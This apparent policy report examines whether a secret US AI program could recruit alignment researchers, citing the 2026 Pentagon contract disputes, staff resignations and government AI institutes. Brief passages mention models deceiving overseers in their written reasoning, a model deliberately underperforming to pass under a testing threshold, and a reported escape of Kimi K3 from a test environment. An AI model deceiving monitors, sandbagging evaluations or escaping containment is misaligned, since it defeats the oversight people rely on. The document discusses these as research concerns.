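In 2026 the US government pressed the leading AI companies to let it use their models for classified work with no limits beyond the law. Employees who objected had to weigh their objections against well-paid jobs, so their choices are the closest evidence so far of how alignment researchers would respond to a secret program. They faced an easier choice than a secret program would present, though. The contracts put commercial models on classified networks, and most of the people who built those models could keep working without a clearance, a move or new limits on publishing.

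### The dispute over any-lawful-use terms

The companies were already doing defense work, so the dispute was about its terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a later court ruling.

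In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put any-lawful-use terms into its AI contracts. These terms let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose, without further limits from the supplier. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept them. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic's Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

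Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon could still buy from another company, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains, but it could not punish Anthropic for refusing. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

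Anthropic did not change its position. On October 13 it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Officials did not all agree about the blacklist, and a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm it in September after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

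Anthropic says its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The refusal did the Pentagon much less harm. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael was defending his department's decision, so his remark that the change had "been great" is weak evidence, but the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models for most of this work in about six months. It would have more trouble replacing a few dozen people who knew how an unfinished model tended to misbehave.

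OpenAI announced its own classified deal on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees and customers protested anyway, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

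Google's deal became public in late April. It states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's contract seemed to include some real guarantee on surveillance, though the company had published only part of the contract. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. Nolan names six that had accepted any-lawful-use terms: Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

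### How many employees protested

The best-documented protests took place at Google, partly because its employees had succeeded before. About 4,000 of them eventually signed a 2018 petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis program, and Google let the contract lapse.

| Protest | People who took part | Group they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Petition against Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 85,000 employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company |
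| Petition to chief scientist Jeff Dean, February 2026 | About 250 | Google DeepMind and Google Research |
| Letter asking Google to refuse classified work, April–May 2026 | Over 600, later about 1,000 | About 190,000 Alphabet employees |
| Vote to seek union recognition at DeepMind in London, 2026 | 98 percent of voters in favor | DeepMind members of one union |

About 5 percent of Alphabet's employees signed against Maven, compared with about 0.5 percent who signed the 2026 letter. Opinion probably changed less than this drop suggests. Most Alphabet employees do not build AI, so the share among those who do must be higher than 0.5 percent. One DeepMind researcher also told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the letter, or even the deal, because Google never clearly announced it. No published count separates alignment researchers from other signers.

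The 98 percent vote is even harder to interpret. Only members of the Communication Workers Union voted (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), and people who disliked the campaign had little reason to join. The members want Google to restore its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, which it dropped in 2025. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

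After talks with management failed, two unions asked a British government committee on November 12 to order a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). DeepMind says it has listened to both supporters and opponents and acted in good faith. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on December 1 that about 1,200 people would be eligible to vote. A ballot would measure opinion much better than a petition, because it would count those who disagreed. But some people might vote for a union because of pay or job security, so the result would not cleanly measure opposition to military work.

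Several things had changed since Google gave in over Maven. By late April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google's refusal would not have kept AI off classified networks. The treatment of Anthropic had also shown executives the possible consequences of refusing. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power, and that Google had made organizing harder by shutting down internal mailing lists and its internal social network. All these changes would have made Google less likely to give in again, so it is unclear from the outcome which mattered most.

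Employee protests in 2018 led Google to leave Project Maven, but the program continued, and by 2026 Palantir was supplying its software. A secret state program would have no outside customers to lose and no competitor for its employees to point to as an example, so protest inside it would probably achieve less than it did at Google or OpenAI.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, is the clearest case of an alignment researcher who resigned over a classified contract. His account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, begins in January, when Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people. Turner objected to Google's sales of cloud services to the department, and he widened his campaign when the Pentagon began demanding terms that allowed any lawful use.

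Turner organized the petition to Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned but could not easily do without Dean. Dean did sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that the brief and the memory of Maven had made some officials wary of relying on Google. The protests may therefore have slowed the deal, but there is no sign that they improved its terms.

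Turner also sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner. Google signed a few weeks later. Turner learned about it from a chat group at 11:45 p.m. and left the company on June 9.

His account is detailed, but it is one participant's version. He concludes that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But Dean could have made the threat without winning any, since Google was also weighing what had happened to Anthropic.

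One of Turner's objections came directly from alignment research. Developers can often detect that a model is deceiving people if they read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's staff could not do this on a sealed military network, and he did not expect the military to have people trained to do it. This is a reason to keep advanced models off such networks, but it is equally a reason for some alignment researchers to get clearances, because otherwise nobody qualified would be monitoring the models. Turner chose to leave, but a colleague with the same worry could reasonably have asked to work on the classified network.

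He did not join another AI company and now works as an independent alignment researcher. If he left a secret program in the same way, he would still be contributing to the field.

### Kalinowski, Mayrhofer and Liguori

The other three people who publicly resigned over the contracts did not work on alignment. Caitlin Kalinowski led hardware at OpenAI and announced her resignation on March 7, eight days after its deal. She wrote that AI "has an important role in national security", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal* (2026). She objected that OpenAI had rushed, without settling the limits on surveillance and on weapons that kill without human authorization. She might well have accepted the same work under more carefully negotiated terms.

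René Mayrhofer, Google's director for Android platform security, titled his resignation letter "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". Collins reports in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that he also criticized the company for abandoning its carbon goals. But he thought the Pentagon deal was worse because, in his view, the current US government had repeatedly broken international law while calling its actions lawful.

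Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI for routing electricity through power grids. She was already troubled by Google's contract with the Israeli government when the Pentagon deal became public. The next day she stopped working, using sick leave and vacation, and in October she resigned (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She is an Italian living in London, so the citizenship rule would have kept her out of an American secret program anyway, and a tally of lost researchers should not count her under both citizenship and protest.

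An early count of resignations can also easily be too low. Turner left six weeks after Google's deal and Liguori almost six months after it, so a count at the end of May would have missed both. More resignations were still coming in the fall. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report based on interviews with several DeepMind workers, some of whom had recently resigned.

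Dean left Google in August. Turner praised him for honoring his pledge, but Dean did not give the Pentagon deal as a reason for leaving. He was by far the most senior of these people, so counting his departure as a protest resignation would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### What the objectors objected to

None of the four said they left because of secrecy in research, the defining feature of a secret program. They had not faced it, because Google had not classified their work. They and their colleagues did complain about other kinds of secrecy. Google negotiated without telling its staff, and the researcher who spoke to Nolan worried that the military would use his work in ways he could not see. Researchers in a compartmented program would always have reason for that worry.

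The lack of binding limits mattered most to Turner and Kalinowski. This objection is the easiest for a program to answer, at least on paper, by accepting limits that someone outside the chain of command can enforce.

Distrust of the current government is harder to address. It was Mayrhofer's main reason and part of Turner's, and one DeepMind union supporter told Steinhorn they had joined because AI is useful to authoritarian governments, including the American one. Someone who thinks officials will call anything lawful will not trust their promise to follow the law. The treatment of Anthropic and the June ban on foreign access to its models probably deepened this distrust. It might fade under another president, but a researcher who signed a lifelong secrecy agreement would also have to consider every future president.

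Liguori fits none of these categories well. She objected to helping kill people, whoever set the rules, and wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society was a "terrible idea". Better contract terms would therefore probably not have kept her.

Some researchers leave because they fear AI itself, and Jacob Coxon is the best recent example. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that about 100 million people saw his posts. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested and cited competitive pressure as well as safety concerns. Giving up that money makes his stated reasons more believable.

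Coxon left Anthropic even though it had refused the Pentagon's terms at great cost. Limits on military use do not reassure someone who thinks the technology itself may be uncontrollable. A single national program might ease the commercial pressure that Coxon blamed, but its cleared researchers could not warn the public within hours, as he did, because they would have to submit the warning for pre-publication review.

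Enforceable limits might have kept Kalinowski and perhaps Turner. Mayrhofer would have needed a government he trusted, and Coxon would have needed evidence that the work was safe or a real prospect of slowing down. Five cases are too few to estimate how common each position is, especially since they include only people willing to talk to journalists.

### The people who stayed

Most of the people who signed the 2026 letter kept their jobs. Even if 20 of the roughly 1,000 signers had resigned, well above the number of named cases, 98 percent would have stayed. About a dozen people resigned over Maven, according to press reports at the time, equal to about 0.3 percent of those who signed the Maven letter.

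There is even less data on alignment researchers. The 2025 forum count put DeepMind's technical safety researchers at 30, and Turner is the only one publicly known to have resigned over the deal, which is about 3 percent. With so few people, the real chance of leaving could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 17 percent, even if the count is right and nobody else left quietly.

People who stayed did not necessarily approve. Some had unvested stock, families or visas to consider, and some stayed to fight their employer's policies. Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a union might restore employees' lost influence by winning them a say in ethics reviews or even a seat on Alphabet's board. A program would count people like this researcher as retained even while they actively opposed its policies.

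Hassabis has made the best-known argument for staying. He first wanted legal guarantees that DeepMind's technology would be safe, then decided it was more useful to build trust and keep a seat "at the table", where he could help settle safety questions as they arose. He has also argued that AI companies need to work with democratic governments so that democratic values prevail. Google told its employees that it "proudly" works with the US military.

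Turner replies that Hassabis's seat at the table achieved nothing. Hassabis was in place throughout the negotiations, yet employees did not get a single binding limit. Turner asks when influence would succeed if it failed on so clear a question. He adds that when people make a pledge and then stay quiet, everyone learns to take their next pledge less seriously.

His reply is convincing about how AI is used, but less so about its safety. Executives and government lawyers decide what a contract allows, and alignment researchers have little say. Researchers have much more influence over whether their own team tests a model properly or reports a bad result, which is the influence most of them would want in a secret program. Google's ethics review also had some effect in the same period, since the company dropped out of bidding for a military drone contract. Under a contract that allows any lawful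 use, though, Google would usually not learn how the military was using its model, so its reviewers would have little to examine.

Michael defended the contracts by arguing that soldiers should not depend on a single supplier, and the appeals court's majority worried that a company's restrictions could fail soldiers in combat. An engineer who shares those concerns might think it irresponsible to refuse. If the earlier surveys of AI professionals are a fair guide, there are many such people, but they rarely publish essays about deciding to stay, so the public record of 2026 underrepresents them.

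Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a counterexample to the idea that the most worried researchers leave first. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but continued to lead the team.

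### The secrecy researchers already accept

Alignment researchers at companies already work under a good deal of secrecy. They generally cannot publish a model's weights, the details of its training data or the methods that give their employer an advantage. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, placing a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic and lengthening the approval process for others. Alignment papers may face fewer obstacles, because publishing them seldom helps a competitor catch up, but the researchers still work with models and results that they cannot discuss with friends at other companies.

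Few researchers have publicly resigned over such rules. Together with earlier studies of how much scientists value publishing, this suggests that ordinary confidentiality would deter only a minority of company researchers from joining a secret program. The evidence is less informative about academics and nonprofit staff, who had the chance to accept company secrecy and often chose not to.

Researchers have objected much more strongly to rules that stop them from warning people. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. After an outcry over the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from it. The next month 13 current and former employees of AI companies published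 an open letter asking for the right to raise concerns about risk with the public, company boards and regulators, though they accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

That distinction is probably the best guide to how these researchers would see classification. Many would give up the right to publish a method, but far fewer would readily give up the right to say that a system is dangerous. A secret program would take away both rights unless it gave them a trusted outsider to tell. Kokotajlo risked his shares, while an employee who disclosed classified evidence could go to prison.

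A company can come to resemble a classified employer without any law requiring it, as Google did in 2026. It signed a contract for the secret use of a model its employees had built, and some of them learned of the contract from the news. Researchers who tolerated that may find a secret program less of a change than they expect. Or they may conclude, as Turner did, that they had already accepted too much.

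### Travel limits in China

China has reportedly tried to keep AI researchers by making it harder for them to go abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travelers would reveal confidential information, or that Americans might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. People who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and brief officials when they returned.

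Around the same time, The Information reported that DeepSeek, whose low-cost models had surprised American competitors that January, had restricted foreign travel for some employees, and that its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some of their passports. These reports rely largely on unnamed sources and do not show how many researchers the rules cover.

The passport rules are much looser than the limits in the Soviet Union's closed cities. A DeepSeek researcher can presumably still resign and work for another Chinese company, so the rules keep people in the country more than in a particular job. They mainly help retain people who might otherwise have left, and DeepSeek's employees may mostly want to stay, since the company is prestigious and close to home. In that case, the rules retain almost nobody and annoy everyone they cover.

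Travel limits probably do the most harm to recruitment. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of returning home has to consider that leaving again may be difficult, and China has spent years trying to attract such people. An American program that adopted Aschenbrenner's "reduced freedom to leave" would face the same problem with its own recruits, most of whom could take a job that let them leave whenever they liked.

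Travel restrictions would hurt alignment researchers more than most other staff, because their field is small and international, and a researcher who cannot travel loses touch with much of it. A program could keep such a researcher for years, but they could become less useful each year as public methods they had not heard about overtook the ones they knew.

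## Government AI safety institutes as employers

Some governments already employ alignment researchers, mostly at AI safety institutes, public bodies that test and study advanced AI. Britain and the United States both announced institutes in November 2023. The British institute has become a respected research employer, while the American one had no permanent director in late 2026. In June 2026, President Trump ordered separate, classified testing, with the National Security Agency in a leading role.

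### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. AISI initially advertised "over 30 technical staff". AISI's *About* later gave a figure of more than 100, plus teams for policy, strategy and operations. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100, so the two totals probably cover different groups. Only some staff work on alignment. AISI gives seven examples of its research areas, including hacking and influence on people's opinions, but only alignment and control are squarely about models that don't behave as intended. If the technical staff were spread evenly, fewer than 30 would work on those two areas.

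The UK AI Security Institute hired senior staff from the places where a secret program would want to recruit. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until 2026, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, and Yarin Gal, a research director, was a professor. Adam Beaumont, interim director in the spring of 2026, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

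Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times. A "technical talent allowance" on top of base salary puts this well above the usual civil service limit. It is still far below company pay, and many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some called a "tour of duty". Giving up shares can cost them more than taking a lower salary. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. At that valuation, $10,000 of stock from the start of 2023 would be worth $2.25 million, ignoring the new shares Anthropic issued.

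The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to AISI's *Careers*. Its rules for non-technical jobs are stricter. Xander Davies, an American, runs the team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, a job a Briton could not do in a classified American program. Some of the institute's posts require no vetting. For those that need Security Check, two years of recent residence in Britain are usually enough, though the government generally expects five.

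These rules let foreign researchers work at the institute but don't always give them access to classified meetings. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said that clearance requirements can keep experts without a long history in Britain from sharing what they know in classified settings. He also criticized rigid promotion rules and warned that hiding applicants' names and scoring interviews by a standard scheme can make it harder to spot unusual technical talent. The institute avoided some of these problems by piloting "Class Approvals", a faster hiring route that keeps the interviews and the oversight.

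AISI staff can publish, and much of their output is public, including software that other researchers use to test models. In December 2025 the institute released its first report on trends in the most advanced AI, based on two years of testing. But it shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Even so, its researchers usually have public work to show their next employer.

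Irving's own account is the most useful evidence on why an alignment researcher would take such a job. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that when he left DeepMind he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise policymakers, since serious research needed the access and scale of an AI company. He now calls that "a bad take". He argues that company safety teams tend toward a narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that an independent group can try others. He also valued being inside a government. In his first days he helped get the technical details right in a set of international safety commitments, and later he saw the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model reach officials in several countries. He found that bureaucratic friction eased over time because the team gained more freedom by producing results.

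Irving was also trying to recruit his successor, so he had reason to be generous. But he was leaving, and departing employees are usually freer to complain.

Several leaders left or changed roles in 2026. Irving moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and to start an alignment research nonprofit, and planned to keep advising the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up her full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances. The institute also lists Gal as a former research director. Henry de Zoete had replaced Beaumont as director by September 7, when Byrne complained to him that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a parliamentary committee (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). By the end of November he shared the job,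 according to de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

None of the leaders' stated reasons for leaving involved secrecy or military work, although people who leave for political reasons sometimes cite family. The institute does not appear to publish an attrition rate, and leaders' departures are a poor guide to whether other staff stay. In October 2026, AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* contained only eight entries. At least four were general invitations to express interest, but one was a vacancy for someone to lead a strand of alignment work. The list may have been short because the institute fills its posts easily or because it had reached its budget. A few weeks later the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

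The institute also pays researchers it doesn't employ. By February 2026, its Alignment Project had £27 million in total funding and had supported 60 research projects. A professor who won't move to London or apply for a clearance can contribute this way.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the Commerce Department. In April 2024 the institute hired Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, to lead its safety work. He helped develop the standard method of training models on human preferences. So the American government could attract researchers of his standing too, at least in 2024.

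The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, weeks after Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI policies. That month, the press reported plans to dismiss as many as 500 probationary NIST employees. Such cuts threaten a new body most because nearly everyone in it is a recent hire. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff lost their jobs. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, kept it within NIST, and told it to develop tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, among others.

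ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. If each employee's pay and benefits came to $250,000 a year, that would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computers. US civil service posts normally go only to citizens, so the center also has a much smaller pool of candidates than the British institute.

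In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the center. Burns had worked on alignment at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where his pay would have been far higher. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration over military contracts. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from a Commerce Department official, who said the department preferred someone else and Burns was still being brought on board.

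On either account, the government found a qualified alignment researcher who was willing to take the job, then lost him for reasons unrelated to pay, secrecy or citizenship. Most alignment researchers who have worked with the best models did so at a handful of companies. If a dispute with one of those companies can disqualify its former staff, a secret program would lose part of an already small pool, and the remaining researchers would wonder whether they would be disqualified next.

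Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director has been the center's acting director since then. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that the White House had forced Fall out too.

In June the White House also reportedly told the center to stop publishing its test findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to officials asking them to let the research appear "to the extent possible", because companies and outside researchers learn from it (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In July the center and the British institute still published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but ABC News reported that publication had stopped by November.

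In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. By then the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury the center's findings, while supporters think being closer to the president could bring it attention and money. Alignment researchers would probably share the critics' worry, because the value of their work depends on someone acting on a bad result.

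Congress could make the center harder to reorganize by writing it into law. A House committee approved a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would not by itself stop a president from replacing the director.

### Classified testing and the National Security Agency

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Models above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary scheme, their developers are asked to give the government access up to 30 days before other partners get it.

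The NSA has the most power in this arrangement. Its director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it and when to share the results with developers and researchers. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). By early December VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

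Who runs the tests is not public, but the obvious candidate is the agency's AI Security Center, which it announced in 2023 to protect AI used in national security systems. Its staff would mostly need to understand hacking, because the order covers what a model can do, not whether it does what its developers intend. Alignment researchers may take part, but there is no public sign of it, and the task defined in the order does not require them.

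Leaving alignment researchers out altogether would be a mistake, because testing raises two problems they work on. A model that recognized a test and deliberately did badly could fall below the threshold, and the British institute already studies whether models notice they are being tested. Testers also need to contain the models they test. According to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet.

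The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch the agency's errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from government-funded research centers run by universities and nonprofits, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared technical staff, and they take no money from the companies whose models they would judge. Like the weapons laboratories, they can hire outside the civil service. The drawback is that independent assessment would add a step to a process that allows about a month for a decision.

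### Which features go with successful hiring

| Feature | UK institute | US center | NSA model testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness of output | Publishes much, keeps a lot private | Published until mid-2026, then stopped | Classified |
| Independence from military use | Civilian ministry that works with security agencies | Civilian department that works with military and intelligence agencies | Part of the Defense Department |
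| Highest ordinary pay | About $195,000 | Just under $200,000 | Similar, with higher rates for some specialists |
| Political stability | Three prime ministers from two parties, rising budget | Three names, and three people in charge during 2026 | Permanent agency, new testing role |
| Hiring record | From about 30 to more than 100 technical staff | No permanent head | Unknown for alignment researchers |

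The London and Washington institutes have almost identical pay ceilings, so pay doesn't explain the difference between them. It may still limit hiring at both, because each hires from the minority of researchers who will work for a fraction of company pay. A government that needed hundreds of people instead of dozens might exhaust that minority.

Political stability is the explanation that best fits the record. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded the British institute, and his Labour successors Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham kept it. Burnham took office in July 2026 promising major reform, as Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) note, yet within months he had given the AI minister a Cabinet seat and increased the institute's funding. In early 2025 Starmer's government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, a few months before the Americans made a similar change, and the institute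 kept growing. Renaming an institute evidently does little harm if its budget, managers and work stay in place.

Stability is only part of the explanation, though. The British institute has about eight times the money, so it had far more posts to fill. It can also hire foreigners such as Davies, which is probably as important as anything in the table.

The evidence on openness is mixed. Burns accepted his post while the center was still publishing and left before the ban on publishing, so the ban cannot have caused the center's first leadership crisis of 2026. The British institute shows that researchers will tolerate a good deal of private work if they can publish the rest. Neither case shows what would happen if they could publish nothing.

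Independence from the military is the hardest feature to judge, because neither institute is fully independent. The British institute recruits from intelligence agencies and works with them, and this has not caused any well-known resignation. But its staff look for dangers in other people's models, which is easier to accept than helping to build a weapon. Someone like Sofia Liguori, who left DeepMind because she objected to helping kill people, might be comfortable there and still refuse to join a military program.

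These judgments are rough because the three employers differ in so many ways. The share of job offers that researchers accepted each year, broken down by nationality and previous employer, would be much better evidence, and both institutes must have those records.

### Testing models is different from building them in secret

The British institute's success is weak evidence that a secret state AI program could hire the same people. Most of the institute's staff can publish some of their work, tell friends what they do and leave without asking permission. Irving could go straight from the institute to a nonprofit in the same field, but after a secret program he might have had to submit his new papers to government reviewers.

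The institute's mission also weakens the comparison with a secret program. Sunak said that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework", and many people joined the institute to provide an outside check. A state that built its own models would be checking its own work, so some of the researchers most attracted to the institute might be the least willing to join the program.

A secret program would have one advantage over the institutes as an employer, because it could give its staff full access to the internals of the best models. The institutes see only what companies choose to show them. The New York Times reports that the British researchers do not learn how the leading models were trained, although their institute claims privileged access to companies' development methods. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the Financial Times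 reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The government replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Access could get worse, because the American testing framework is unpublished and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Irving accepts that some research, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the best models, is easiest inside the company that built them.

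The "tour of duty" may not work in a secret program either. Irving spent about two years at the institute, and a short stay makes a large pay cut easier to accept. But a researcher who joined a secret program for two years and waited eight months for a clearance would spend a third of that time without access to the model.

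## A worked estimate of how many would join and stay

A simple model can combine the losses from citizenship rules, vetting, refusal and attrition into a rough headcount:

staff after *t* years = pool × share eligible × share cleared × share willing × (1 − yearly attrition)^*t*

The estimate starts with everyone who does alignment research. Each share applies only to the people left after the previous step, so the share willing to join is a share of the citizens who could get a security clearance, not of the whole field.

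Suppose the pool is 1,000 people. If 40 percent are eligible, that leaves 400. If officials clear 90 percent of those, 360 remain, and if 30 percent of them are willing, 108 join. If a quarter then leave each year, 81 remain after one year and about 61 after two.

### Better values for a closed program

Those round numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. The table replaces them with the best available values for a closed American program, which does all its alignment research in secret, employs only citizens and recruits from outside. A "proxy" is a measurement of something similar, and a "guess" is not based on any close measurement.

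| Input | Value | Plausible range | Kind of evidence | Discussed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1,000 | 770–1,550 | Rough count | Foreign nationals in alignment research |
| Share eligible | 50% | 40–60% | Proxy | Foreign nationals in alignment research |
| Share cleared | 90% | 85–95% | Proxy | Security clearance |
| Share willing | 15% | 5–35% | Guess | Surveys and job-choice studies |
| Yearly attrition | 20% | 10–25% | Proxy | AI researchers who left, stayed or refused |
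| Wait for clearance | 8 months | 5–12 months | Measured, for contractors' staff in general | Security clearance |

About three-quarters of the field works for American organizations. Half of the US AI workforce was born in the United States, so at least half of the people at those organizations are probably citizens. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, 81 percent of the AI professionals who gave their citizenship were Americans, but that figure may be high because foreign nationals had less reason to answer questions about Pentagon work. Multiplying three-quarters by 50 and 81 percent puts the share of the field who are US citizens at American organizations at roughly 40 to 60 percent.

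The clearance rate is the least worrying input. In Jones's figures, clearance refusals stayed below one in ten even at the intelligence agencies. FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* gives a refusal rate of 9.2 percent for the National Security Agency, taken from another official report. Candidates who give up during vetting count as unwilling here, so they are not subtracted twice.

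Willingness to join is the weakest input. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 36 percent would have expressed interest in a defense contract, but they could have kept their employer and their pay. Halving that figure to allow for the program's pay, wait and secrecy gives 18 percent, which this estimate cautiously rounds down to 15. The factor of one-half is a guess. The larger RAND survey doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because it asked about comfort with military AI, not about taking a job, and CSET puts its response rate at 1.1 percent.

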